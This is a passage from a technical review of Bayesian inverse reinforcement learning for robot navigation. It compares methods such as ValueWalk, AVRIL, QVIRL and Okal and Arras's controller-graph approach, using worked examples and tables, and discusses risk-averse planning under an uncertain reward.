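These calculations are simple enough to differentiate, which allows ValueWalk to use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This form of MCMC follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves that it still has a good chance of accepting. To measure the effect of each change, Bajgar and colleagues also ran PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample, which corrects for the similarity of consecutive samples:

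| Method | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of 13, and working from Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24. At these rates, 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. On the nine-cell grid, the two methods' posteriors showed no statistically significant difference, so ValueWalk was no less accurate there.

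In continuous spaces, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that computes the Q-values. This version can learn from recorded transitions alone, without a model of the dynamics. It leaves out the determinant, so its samples follow the true posterior only approximately. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, the leading faster method, to come close to the expert's performance. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, even though ValueWalk's largest network had only two layers of 24 units.

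### Fitting a distribution

AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) is fast because it uses variational inference. This technique adjusts the parameters of a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, to match the posterior as closely as possible, rather than drawing samples from it.

In AVRIL, one neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward in each state, and another gives a single estimate of each Q-value. Training makes the demonstrated actions likely under the Q-values while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior. A further term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises Q-values that imply improbable rewards. AVRIL therefore solves no planning problems, and its original version needs no model of the dynamics.

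AVRIL's weakness is that it learns only one estimate of each Q-value. Different rewards imply different Q-values, so tying the rewards to one set of Q-values makes the posterior too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compared AVRIL with ValueWalk on a nine-cell grid. With $\lambda = 0.2$, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five cells where it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost zero in eight cells, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

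Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. Its 90% intervals contained a state's true reward only 52% of the time, even though they had tuned $\lambda$ in its favour. They developed a competing method, but an error this large is hard to attribute to an unfair comparison.

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL) fits a distribution to the Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers that determines how strongly the Q-value correlates with others. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values, from which QVIRL derives the rewards.

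It needs three approximations:

- **The best action's value.** The formula for the reward contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. If two actions have independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the better one has a mean of 0.56. The method replaces the maximum with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance.
- **The likelihood.** Averaging the noisy-choice formula over uncertain Q-values has no exact solution, so the method uses an approximate formula. Suppose that $\beta = 2$ and one action is better by 1 on average. If the two Q-values are uncertain but always rise and fall together, the better action has a probability of 88%. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the probability is only about 75%.
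- **The distance from the prior.** In continuous spaces, the method compares the rewards with the prior only at sampled transitions. The designer has to choose how much this comparison counts, which affects the width of the posterior.

On the 8-by-8 grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. Its policies scored 71 on a scale where random behaviour is 0 and the optimal policy is 100, compared with 75 for ValueWalk and $-22$ for AVRIL. So QVIRL lost little accuracy on these small problems.

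QVIRL also runs on much larger problems. It is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, in the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces no posterior.

The evidence that the posterior is accurate does not extend to pixel inputs, because no reference posterior exists for these games. QVIRL predicted the expert's actions in held-out games better than the other methods, with a log-likelihood of $-2.09$ in Pong and $-5.19$ in Space Invaders. But if these are averages per action, guessing at random among the six actions would do better, at $-1.79$. The prior also took considerable manual work, because Bajgar and colleagues combined four ways of comparing images and set their weights separately for each game.

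The test closest to navigation is a simulated highway, where the agent observes the positions and velocities of its own car and the four nearest vehicles, then changes lane or speed. QVIRL reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up after three demonstrations.

The grids resemble a floor plan, but only the agent moves in them. None of these benchmarks contains pedestrians, and software generated the demonstrations in all the tests of ValueWalk and QVIRL. The results therefore show how well the methods compute a posterior, but not whether that posterior would be accurate for human demonstrators.

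### Several rewards in the same data

The posteriors above assume a single reward, but the people giving demonstrations may have different ones. Suppose that one operator always takes the detour, another always cuts through the group, and each records 10 walks. In the two-route example with $\beta = 0.5$, attributing all 20 walks to one person gives $w = 4$ a posterior probability of more than 99.9%. This penalty describes neither operator, and more walks of the same kind would raise its probability further. Separate penalties of 8 and 0 make the recordings over 80,000 times as likely as a shared penalty of 4 does.

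If the recordings identify the operator, the robot can learn a reward for each operator. If they don't, a nonparametric mixture model can sort the recordings into groups and infer a reward for each group, without the designer fixing the number of groups. A common prior for this is the Chinese restaurant process. Recording $i$ joins an existing group of $n$ recordings with probability $n/(i-1+\eta)$ and starts a new group with probability $\eta/(i-1+\eta)$. With $\eta = 1$ and the first nine recordings in one group, the tenth has a 10% probability of starting a new group.

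In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How group individual steps instead of whole walks. Each group has a subgoal. In the simplest version, a subgoal is one state with a positive reward, and all other states have zero reward. The sampler alternates between choosing a subgoal for each group, given its steps, and choosing a group for each step, given the subgoals.

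Only states that the demonstrator visited can be subgoals, so the method can solve all the planning problems in advance. If the recordings cover 150 different cells, it solves 150 problems, however long the sampler runs. The method can also explain a round trip, which a single subgoal reward cannot.

These simple subgoals seem poorly suited to social norms. They can represent a detour around a group as a trip to a point beside it, but not as avoidance of the group, so the subgoal stays where it was when the group moves.

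Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, assign each whole path to a group with its own reward weights. They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with coloured objects and 20 paths from two simulated experts, one drawn to red objects and the other to blue. After 500 rounds of sampling, it had sorted every path correctly. With three experts, it found the right number of groups but often assigned paths to the wrong group, scoring 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

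The weights were much less accurate than the sorting. After scaling to length 1, the inferred weight vectors were on average 1.355 away from the true ones, an angle of about 85 degrees. They were therefore almost unrelated to the true weights, even though Katupilla and Lakshminath say the relevant features were accurately recovered. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL, with one reward for both experts, had a smaller error of 1.194.

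To speed up the sampler, they divided the paths among several processors, or workers, and merged the results after each round:

| Workers | Seconds for 100 rounds | Sorting score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 0.035 |

Running the sampler on eight workers made it 4.79 times as fast but almost destroyed the grouping. Each worker adjusts the weights of its groups independently, and the merging step combines two groups only if their weights agree to within one millionth, so one group can turn into several. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose letting a single process update all the weights, which should remove the problem, but they have not tested it.

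### The methods compared

A robot's position and heading are continuous, so the methods for finite state spaces require either dividing the floor into cells or building a controller graph, whose vertices are sampled robot states.

| Method | State space | Model of the dynamics | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | Finite, small | Required | Samples of the reward |
| Gradient search (Choi and Kim) | Finite | Required | One reward |
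| Sampling near the demonstrations (Michini and How) | Finite | Required | Samples of the reward, informative mainly near the demonstrations |
| Double Metropolis-Hastings | Continuous | Required | Samples of the reward weights |
| Gaussian process IRL | Finite, with rewards that extend to new states through features | Required | One reward |
| AVRIL | Finite or continuous | Optional | Gaussian distribution over rewards, one estimate of each Q-value |
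| ValueWalk | Finite, or continuous with few dimensions | Optional if transitions are recorded | Samples of Q-values and rewards |
| QVIRL | Finite or continuous, including pixels | Optional if transitions are recorded | Joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values, and rewards derived from it |
| Subgoal mixture (Michini and How) | Finite | Required | Samples of groups and their subgoals |
| Parallel mixture sampler (Katupilla and Lakshminath) | Finite | Required | Samples of groups and their reward weights |

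## Learning socially normative navigation from sampled trajectories

Most posterior samplers require a finite set of states. Dividing an airport hall into a fine grid provides one, but the grid has so many cells that solving the decision problem for every candidate reward takes too long. The natural actions on a grid are also moves to neighbouring cells, and a robot with two driven wheels cannot make the sideways ones.

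Okal and Arras (2016), in *Learning socially normative robot navigation behaviors with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, replaced the grid with a graph of movements the robot can execute. They also changed the likelihood to compare each demonstration with a list of sampled paths. A four-page companion paper from the same year describes the method.

### Features and cost maps before 2016

Two earlier projects led up to this method. In 2014, Vasquez and colleagues objected that researchers usually chose features without testing the alternatives. They built software to compare features and algorithms, and used it to evaluate two IRL algorithms with several feature sets in large-scale crowd simulations. According to Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, some of these features described the motion of nearby pedestrians, and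 the learned weights outperformed hand-tuned ones. This result is better evidence for learning than beating a planner that ignores social rules, although simulated pedestrians react only as their programmer expected.

The second project was the SPENCER robot. For its cost map, Triebel and colleagues used the sampler of Michini and How, which concentrates on states near the demonstrations. They also used Gaussian process IRL and 11 expert demonstrations to teach the robot to approach a person. For this task, the state consisted only of the robot's distance and orientation relative to the person.

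Because each state consists of only two numbers, 11 paths can cover a good part of the state space, and the result does not depend on where in the building the person stands. But the state leaves out everything else, such as a companion standing next to the person. Triebel and colleagues wanted the robot to learn a comfortable speed, a suitable direction of approach and the relations within a group, but had so far covered only people standing alone. They show two of the learned paths and give no success rate.

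### The controller graph

A controller graph $\mathcal{G} = \langle V, E, W\rangle$ turns the continuous problem into a small MDP:

- The vertices $V$ are sampled robot states.
- The edges $E$ are short movements from one vertex to another. A local controller, such as a motion primitive (a short, precomputed manoeuvre), carries out each one.
- The weights $W$ describe how reliably each movement reaches its target.

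At each vertex, the robot's actions are the outgoing edges. The graph contains only edges that the robot can drive, so if the robot cannot turn on the spot, the learner never evaluates a path that requires it to. Once the robot has chosen an edge, the local controller determines everything the robot does until the next vertex.

Planning with local controllers over sampled states predates Okal and Arras's work. *Robust Combination of Local Controllers* assigns every point in the space to its nearest sampled milestone, so a robot that misses its target can still select its next controller. Neumann, Pfeiffer and Maass (2007), in *Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive State Graphs*, grow a graph of sampled points towards promising regions. Both methods search for a good policy under given costs or rewards, whereas Okal and Arras use the graph to infer the reward.

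Okal and Arras estimate an edge's weight by simulating the local controller several times and counting how often it reaches the target vertex. The companion paper defines the weight as the "log ratio of success" and keeps only edges with positive weights. This cannot be meant literally, because the logarithm of a success rate is never positive, so the graph would have no edges. The success rate itself works as a transition probability. Failures still add up, since a path of ten edges that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only about 60% of the time. Okal and Arras note that most robots already have finely tuned, almost deterministic controllers.

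The graph starts from states in the demonstrations or from states drawn at random. Starting from the demonstrations seems safer, because if the nearest random vertex is 40 centimetres from the recorded path, moving the path there can turn a pass at 1.3 metres into an intrusion on personal space.

The algorithm then adds vertices near existing ones. It favours regions where the values of neighbouring vertices vary a lot, and vertices on the current best path. On open floor, three neighbouring vertices might have values of $-5.9$, $-6.0$ and $-6.2$, with a variance of about 0.02. Beside a conversation, the values might be $-5$, $-6$ and $-9$, with a variance of about 2.9. Extra vertices are more useful beside the conversation, because a small change of position affects the value more there.

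These values come from the current estimate of the reward. If that estimate includes no penalty for crossing a group, the values vary little around the group and the first criterion adds no vertices there. The second criterion still does, because it adds vertices along the best path, which then runs straight through the group.

### How much smaller the graph is

Okal and Arras write that fewer than 150 vertices can represent an area of "10 m²", for which a grid with 10-centimetre cells would need 10,000 states. But 10 square metres contain only 1,000 such cells, so they probably meant an area 10 metres on each side, which has 10,000. The SPENCER cost map covers a scene with axes from 0 to 10. A case study with the same method gives the robot a map window of "8 m²", which taken literally would be 2.8 metres across, although the robot detects people up to 8 metres away.

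The graph has about 1/67 as many states as the grid for an area of 100 square metres, and about 1/7 as many for 10 square metres.

Much of this saving comes from wider spacing. On 100 square metres, 150 vertices are about 80 centimetres apart, and a grid with cells that wide would have about 156 of them. The graph is still better than that coarse grid, because its edges are paths the robot can drive and its vertices can cluster where precision matters. A one-metre gap between a group and a wall may still contain no vertex, and the learner then cannot consider the detour through it.

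The smaller problem is much faster to solve. If value iteration again takes 44 passes, a grid of 10,000 cells with five actions requires 2.2 million updates, compared with 66,000 for a graph of 150 vertices with ten edges each. The algorithm saves this time for every reward it tries. Simulating each of the 1,500 edges 20 times adds 30,000 short simulations, but the success rates do not depend on the reward, so the algorithm can reuse them for every candidate reward.

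Okal and Arras also reduce the number of unknowns by making the reward a weighted sum of features. After learning, the robot needs to keep only the weights. In the case study, it uses them to compute a new cost map as people move, and an ordinary planner finds the path.

### Demonstrations against sampled rivals

The noisy-choice likelihood compares each demonstrated action with every other action in the same state. Okal and Arras compare whole paths instead. Let $\Xi$ be the set of demonstrations, $\xi^e$ one of them, and $\xi_i^g$ a path that the robot generated in iteration $i$ by following its policy at that time. In iteration $k$, the likelihood is

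$$P(\Xi \mid R) = \prod_{\xi^e \in \Xi} \frac{\exp(\beta\,\zeta(\xi^e,R))}{\exp(\beta\,\zeta(\xi^e,R)) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(\beta\,\zeta(\xi_i^g,R))}$$

The score of a path is the sum of the Q-values along it, under the policy $\pi$ that the robot derives from $R$:

$$\zeta(\xi,R) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The generated paths act as rivals. A reward fits well if it gives the demonstrations higher scores than the rivals. One iteration goes as follows:

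1. Solve the controller graph under the current reward to get a policy.
2. Follow this policy through the graph and add the resulting path to the list of rivals.
3. Score the demonstrations and all the rivals under candidate rewards, and multiply the likelihood by the prior.
4. Choose the next reward, either with PolicyWalk or by searching for the MAP estimate, and return to step 1.

In the two-route example, the path is 6 metres through the group or 10 metres around it. The crossing penalty $w$ is again 0, 4 or 8 with equal prior probability, and $\beta = 0.5$, but this time the operator demonstrates a single detour. To keep the arithmetic simple, we score each path by its total reward instead of the sum of its Q-values.

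The algorithm starts with $w = 0$. The best route then goes through the group and becomes the first rival. This rival's score is $-6-w$ and the demonstration's is $-10$, so the likelihood is $1/(1+e^{0.5(4-w)})$, which equals 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 for the three penalties. The MAP estimate is 8, so in the second iteration the robot generates a path around the group, as the operator did.

If a wrong reward makes an absurd path attractive, the robot generates that path, which then counts against the reward. The procedure therefore concentrates on the mistakes that matter, and no one has to list all the paths through the hall. Because it scores whole paths, it counts an operator's failure to notice a group as one error rather than ten independent ones.

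However, the formula compares every demonstration with the same rival trajectories. If a demonstration is a 20-metre trip and a rival is a 5-metre trip elsewhere, the rival scores higher for reasons unrelated to social norms. The comparison is fair only if the robot generates rivals with the same start and goal as the demonstration.

### The posterior depends on the list of rivals

Once the robot has learned to take the detour, each iteration adds another copy of the detour to the list. The table shows the posterior for the same single demonstration with different lists:

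| Rivals | $w=0$ | $w=4$ | $w=8$ | Mean of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 through | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 6.0 |
| 1 through, 1 around | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 5.6 |
| 1 through, 9 around | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 4.7 |
| 10 through | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 7.1 |

The first row gives the correct posterior, because there are only two routes, and the list and the demonstration together contain each one once. As copies of the detour accumulate, the posterior moves back towards the prior, although the operator's detour is as informative as before. If the algorithm instead stays at a low penalty for ten iterations, copies of the other route make the posterior overconfident. The probability that $w$ is 8 can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on how the search went.

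The MAP estimate is 8 in every row. This may be one reason Okal and Arras found that MAP estimates worked well in their experiments. A robot that uses the posterior to decide when to ask for another demonstration would have a bigger problem, because its uncertainty depends partly on how long the algorithm has been running.

Importance weighting corrects for this. It divides the contribution of each sampled path by the probability of sampling it, so a path that appears nine times as often counts one ninth as much each time. Baghi and Dudek estimate the normalising sum of maximum entropy IRL in this way:

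$$Z(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\xi))}{q(\xi)}\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward and $q(\xi)$ is the probability of sampling path $\xi$. For the third row of the table, the sampling frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9, and the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left[\frac{e^{-0.5(6+w)}}{0.1} + 9\cdot\frac{e^{-5}}{0.9}\right] = e^{-0.5(6+w)} + e^{-5}$$

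This equals the sum over the two routes, so using it as the denominator restores the first row. The correction requires a sampling policy with some randomness, because a policy that always takes the best edge gives every other path zero probability, and weighting cannot correct for paths the robot never samples.

### Later rewards count more than once

Okal and Arras relate their likelihood to the original by treating a whole path as a single action. A single action has one Q-value, which already includes all the rewards that follow it. Adding up the Q-values along a path counts the later rewards again at every step.

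If the path follows the policy, its transitions are deterministic and it has $n$ steps with rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{n-1}$, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{u=0}^{n-1}\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^u\right) r_u$$

Without discounting, the first reward counts once, the second twice and the tenth ten times. (If the demonstration departs from the policy, the Q-values describe what the policy would have done next, not what the operator did.)

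In the airport example, with 4 steps through the group or 7 around it at a cost of 1 each, the detour is better without discounting if the crossing penalty $c$ is above 3. The summed Q-values give the detour a score of $-(1+2+\dots+7) = -28$. The steps of the other path contribute $-10$, and the crossing contributes $-c$ times the number of the step on which it happens:

| Crossing happens on | Score of the path through | Penalty at which the scores tie | Penalty at which the total rewards tie |
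|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | $-10-c$ | 18 | 3 |
| Step 2 | $-10-2c$ | 9 | 3 |
| Step 4 | $-10-4c$ | 4.5 | 3 |

Suppose the crossing happens on the second step, the operator's true penalty is 5, and the operator correctly takes the detour. Under the summed score with $\beta = 1$, this choice has a probability of 0.03%, compared with 88% if the score is the total reward. The learner will therefore favour penalties above 9. A robot with such a reward accepts nine extra steps to avoid a group, when the operator would accept only five. The inferred penalty also depends on where along the path the group stood.

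Discounting does not remove the distortion. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two paths are equally good at a penalty of 1.98, but the scores tie at about 7.4.

The distortion is smaller when the paths have similar lengths. If the crossing path takes 20 steps and the detour 21, and the crossing happens on step 10, the scores tie at a penalty of 2.1 instead of 1. So the method can still learn which features people dislike and produce behaviour that looks reasonable, even though the trade-off between distance and disturbance is off by a factor of two or more.

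A path's score also falls when the algorithm explores the region more thoroughly and splits the path into shorter edges. A 6-metre path made of three 2-metre edges has Q-values of $-6$, $-4$ and $-2$, which add up to $-12$. If the algorithm inserts vertices until the same path has six 1-metre edges, the sum falls to $-21$.

Using the total reward of each path avoids this problem. So does subtracting the value of each state and summing $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$ along the path. Without discounting and with deterministic movements, this sum equals the path's total reward minus the value of the starting state, which is the same for every path from that start. The original likelihood of Ramachandran and Amir does not have this problem because it compares each action only with alternatives in the same state.

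### Five behaviours for an airport

Okal and Arras tested the method in simulation and on a real robot. It learned five behaviours for a busy airport: polite, sociable and rude navigation, merging with a flow of people, and slipstreaming behind someone in a dense crowd.

The rude behaviour is a useful check, because rude demonstrations would have made no difference if the features or the planner had forced the robot to be considerate. It also shows that the method learns whatever the operator demonstrates, so someone still has to decide which demonstrations are normative.

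Slipstreaming requires more informative features than politeness does, including one that depends on which way the person is walking. A reward based on distance alone gives the same value to a robot following one metre behind a person and a robot blocking the person from one metre in front.

Okal and Arras evaluated the behaviours with objective and subjective measures, but the companion paper gives no figures for any of the five. Its main finding is that normative behaviour is possible "with sacrificing functionality". This is almost certainly a slip for "without", since a robot that may neglect its task can obviously follow social norms. The finding bears on a central concern of the SPENCER project, whose aims, as listed in the European Union's research project database CORDIS, include "optimizing the trade-off between objective and subjective performance measures".

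### A case study with 25 trips

In the case study, an expert drove the robot with a joystick to produce 10 demonstrations. The reward had three kinds of features: the distance to people, the distance to the lines between people who belong together, and the robot's heading relative to the goal. The learned weights produced a cost map. A planner searched this map for a path twice a second, and another planner adjusted the path for nearby obstacles 12 times a second.

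The robot travelled between 25 pairs of start and goal positions in a simulated crowd. The baseline was a classical planner that treats people as ordinary obstacles. The measures were intrusions into personal and social space, disturbance of groups, path length, time to the goal and total change in heading.

The two planners differed significantly on all three norm measures. The case study describes this as the learned behaviour passing all the norm tests, but a significant difference shows only that one planner's average is lower than the other's. A path passes a norm test if its count of intrusions is below a threshold, and both planners' averages could be above that threshold.

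The group disturbance results are also in doubt, because the published formula gives a higher score to a robot that keeps farther away. If the software used the formula as printed, a lower score would be a bad result. More likely, the software computed a sensible measure and the printed formula is wrong, but the significance test alone cannot show which formula was used.

The choice of baseline also limits what the experiment shows about learning. Any planner that keeps an extra metre away from people would intrude on them less than one that treats them like any other obstacle. A cost map with hand-chosen weights for the same three kinds of features would have been a more demanding baseline. The 2014 study by Vasquez and colleagues is better evidence on that point, although it used earlier algorithms.

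### Why similar path lengths do not show equal efficiency

The normative paths were longer and involved more turning, as one would expect, but neither difference was statistically significant. According to the case study, this neither confirms nor refutes that normative behaviour is equally efficient, although intuition suggests it may be. The caution is justified, but these data provide little support for the intuition.

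For example, suppose that classical paths average 20 metres, normative paths average 22, and both have a standard deviation of 6 metres because some trips are much longer than others. With 25 trips each, a t-test that treats the two sets as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about $-1.4$ to $5.4$ metres. The difference is not significant, but the interval includes an increase of more than a quarter. If the true increase is 2 metres, an experiment of this size has about a one in five chance of detecting it.

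Most of this uncertainty comes from variation between trips, which is irrelevant here because the robot drove between the same 25 pairs of points with both planners. A paired test uses the difference on each trip. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the interval shrinks to between 1.2 and 2.8 metres, and the same data are clear evidence that politeness makes paths longer. The case study mentions a t-test but not which kind.

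Showing that two planners are about equally efficient requires setting a limit on acceptable extra distance in advance, then checking that the whole interval lies below it. Whether an extra 2 metres is acceptable depends on how much time the passengers have before their flight.

The intrusion counts could reach significance with only 25 trips because the effect on them was probably much larger. A planner that ignores personal space may intrude many times on a single trip. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the learned cost map changes how the robot behaves around people, but weak evidence about the drawbacks of that change.

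### Later work and the missing guarantee

Later papers discuss the method mainly as related work. *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018) describes the graph as a flexible way to capture the task's structure. Baghi and Dudek note the practical advantage that the learned reward works with standard global planners, while local controllers handle the details of movement. They did not include the method in their comparison. They also describe a robotic wheelchair whose developers used Bayesian IRL to learn a reward from colour and depth images for planning paths through crowds.

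*Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, by Fahad, Chen and Guo, uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, and recordings of pedestrians instead of joystick demonstrations. It applies deep maximum entropy IRL to a large public dataset of people walking in an uncontrolled environment. The dataset is far larger than 10 joystick runs, but a robot may not be able to drive the path a pedestrian takes.

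Baghi and Dudek also learned from recorded pedestrians. Their method stores the paths the robot tries while learning to navigate and reuses them, with importance weights, whenever it updates the reward, much as Okal and Arras reuse old rivals. It requires no controller graph or model of the dynamics. The recordings contain positions but not actions, so the method substitutes a constant for the unknown probability of each human action, which Baghi and Dudek call a crude approximation.

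They report better navigation and shorter training than with an earlier deep IRL method, which took about 28 hours to train even after they had cut this from 72. In their simulator, the robot took the place of one recorded pedestrian while the others walked exactly as in the recording, so the test does not show how people would respond to the robot.

These later methods return a single reward. Bajgar and colleagues list Okal and Arras's work as an application of non-Bayesian IRL, among methods that generally learn only a point estimate. The formulation does have a prior, a likelihood and a posterior, but the description fits a robot that runs on the MAP estimate, because that robot behaves the same way whether the posterior is narrow or wide.

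Okal and Arras wrote in 2016 that they were working on formal performance bounds for the algorithm, but no such bounds seem to have followed. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses IRL in general, not this likelihood. The changing list of rivals makes any proof difficult. MCMC methods such as PolicyWalk converge to a fixed distribution, but here every new rival changes the distribution, so samples from early and late iterations belong to different posteriors. If the robot stopped adding rivals after some number of iterations and only then started to collect samples, the samples would converge to a definite posterior, but it would still be the wrong one unless importance weights corrected for how the robot had chosen its rivals.

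## Planning and asking for demonstrations under an uncertain reward

A robot with a posterior over rewards, instead of a single reward, can be more careful where the evidence is weak and work out when another demonstration is worth asking for.

The operator in the two-route example took the detour on two of three walks, which gave crossing penalties of 0, 4 and 8 posterior probabilities of 0.05, 0.54 and 0.40. The detour there was 10 metres long, and the robot took it. Suppose that in a new hall the route through the group is still 6 metres long, but the detour is 13:

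| Crossing penalty | Probability | Cost of going through | Cost of going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 10 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 14 | 13 |
| Average | | 11.4 | 13 |

A robot that plans with the posterior mean goes through the group. This minimises its expected loss but has a 40% chance of being the wrong choice. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because the highest possible cost is 14 for going through and 13 for going around.

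### Worst cases and tail risk

The worst-case rule chooses the policy

$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_R V^\pi(R)$$

where the minimum covers every reward the robot considers possible, however improbable. If the posterior also gave a penalty of 100 a probability of 0.1%, the robot would accept any detour shorter than 106 metres. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that ignoring average performance leads to overly cautious behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

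They use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes. Let $X$ be the value of a policy under a reward drawn from the posterior. At a level of $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR is the average of $X$ over the worst 5% of the posterior. For a finite set of sampled rewards, the exact definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

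The penalty of 100 makes up only 2% of this tail, and the penalty of 8 makes up the rest. The robot then accepts a detour of up to 15.8 metres instead of 106.

Brown and colleagues' planner maximises a mixture of the two goals, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]$, which is the mean alone at $\lambda = 1$ and the tail alone at $\lambda = 0$. In the new hall with the original three penalties, the robot goes around if $\lambda$ is below 0.38. A policy's value under each sampled reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a linear programme can find the best policy. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions.

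### Caution needs a reference point

Demonstrations do not determine the zero point of a reward. Under any candidate reward, adding the same amount to every route between two points changes neither the operator's choice probabilities nor the decision of a robot that plans with the mean reward. But it can reverse a worst-case decision. Suppose the designer measures each route relative to the one through the group, so that this route is always worth 0. The detour is then worth $-7$, $-3$ or $+1$, depending on the candidate reward. Its worst case is $-7$, so the cautious robot now cuts through the group.

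*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compared several reference points in simulation. If the starting state is always worth zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average behaviour from the training environment is worth zero, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. The second option worked best in the paper's tests. It also seems better suited to an airport, where stopping in front of hurrying passengers is not cautious.

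The same issue appeared when Brown and colleagues tested their planner on a small grid of white and red cells. The single demonstration avoided red but did not show how bad red was. With $\lambda = 0$, the planner took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When they measured value relative to the demonstrator's path instead, the planner avoided red completely.

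### The price of caution

A cautious robot gives up some average value. In the new hall, taking the detour lowers the average value by 1.6 and raises the worst-case value by 1.

In their tests of QVIRL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, Bajgar and colleagues planned once for the posterior mean and once for the worst 10% of the posterior. The reference sampler, ValueWalk, supplied the posterior for evaluating every policy. The scale is the same as before, with random behaviour at 0 and the optimal policy at 100:

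| Method and goal | Average over the posterior | Average over its worst 10% | Under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| ValueWalk, tail | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL, mean | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL, tail | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |

With the accurate posterior, caution reduced the average by 4.4 points and improved the tail by 2.2. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, it reduced the average by 16.8 points and improved the tail by 0.7, which is well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. A cautious planner depends on those tails, so it needs a more accurate posterior than a planner that uses the mean.

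Planning for the posterior mean can already be fairly cautious. In the worst 10% of the posterior, ValueWalk's mean policy scored 59.9, while the policy optimal under the true reward scored $-4.1$.

### Terrain that nobody demonstrated

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, put this kind of caution into a single cost map that an ordinary planner can use. Their robot drives outdoors, and its reward depends on the terrain. The method works as follows:

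1. List the candidate rewards. Each terrain can have a weight of $-2$, $-1$, 0 or 1, so three terrains give $4^3 = 64$ weight vectors.
2. Compute the posterior probability of each vector from a maximum entropy likelihood and a prior. One prior treats all vectors alike, except that it excludes the four with equal weights for every terrain, since any demonstration would fit those. The other, a Dirichlet prior, can express a known preference among terrains.
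3. Find the marginal distribution of each weight. For mud, this means adding up the probabilities of all vectors in which mud has the weight $k$, which gives $p(k)$.
4. Compute the entropy of each marginal, scaled to lie between 0 (certain) and 1 (all four values equally likely):

$$H = -\frac{\sum_k p(k)\log p(k)}{\log 4}$$

5. If $H$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, give the terrain the lowest weight, $-2$. Otherwise, use the mean of the marginal.

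(The published formula divides by the logarithm of 64, but the reported entropies are only possible with 4.)

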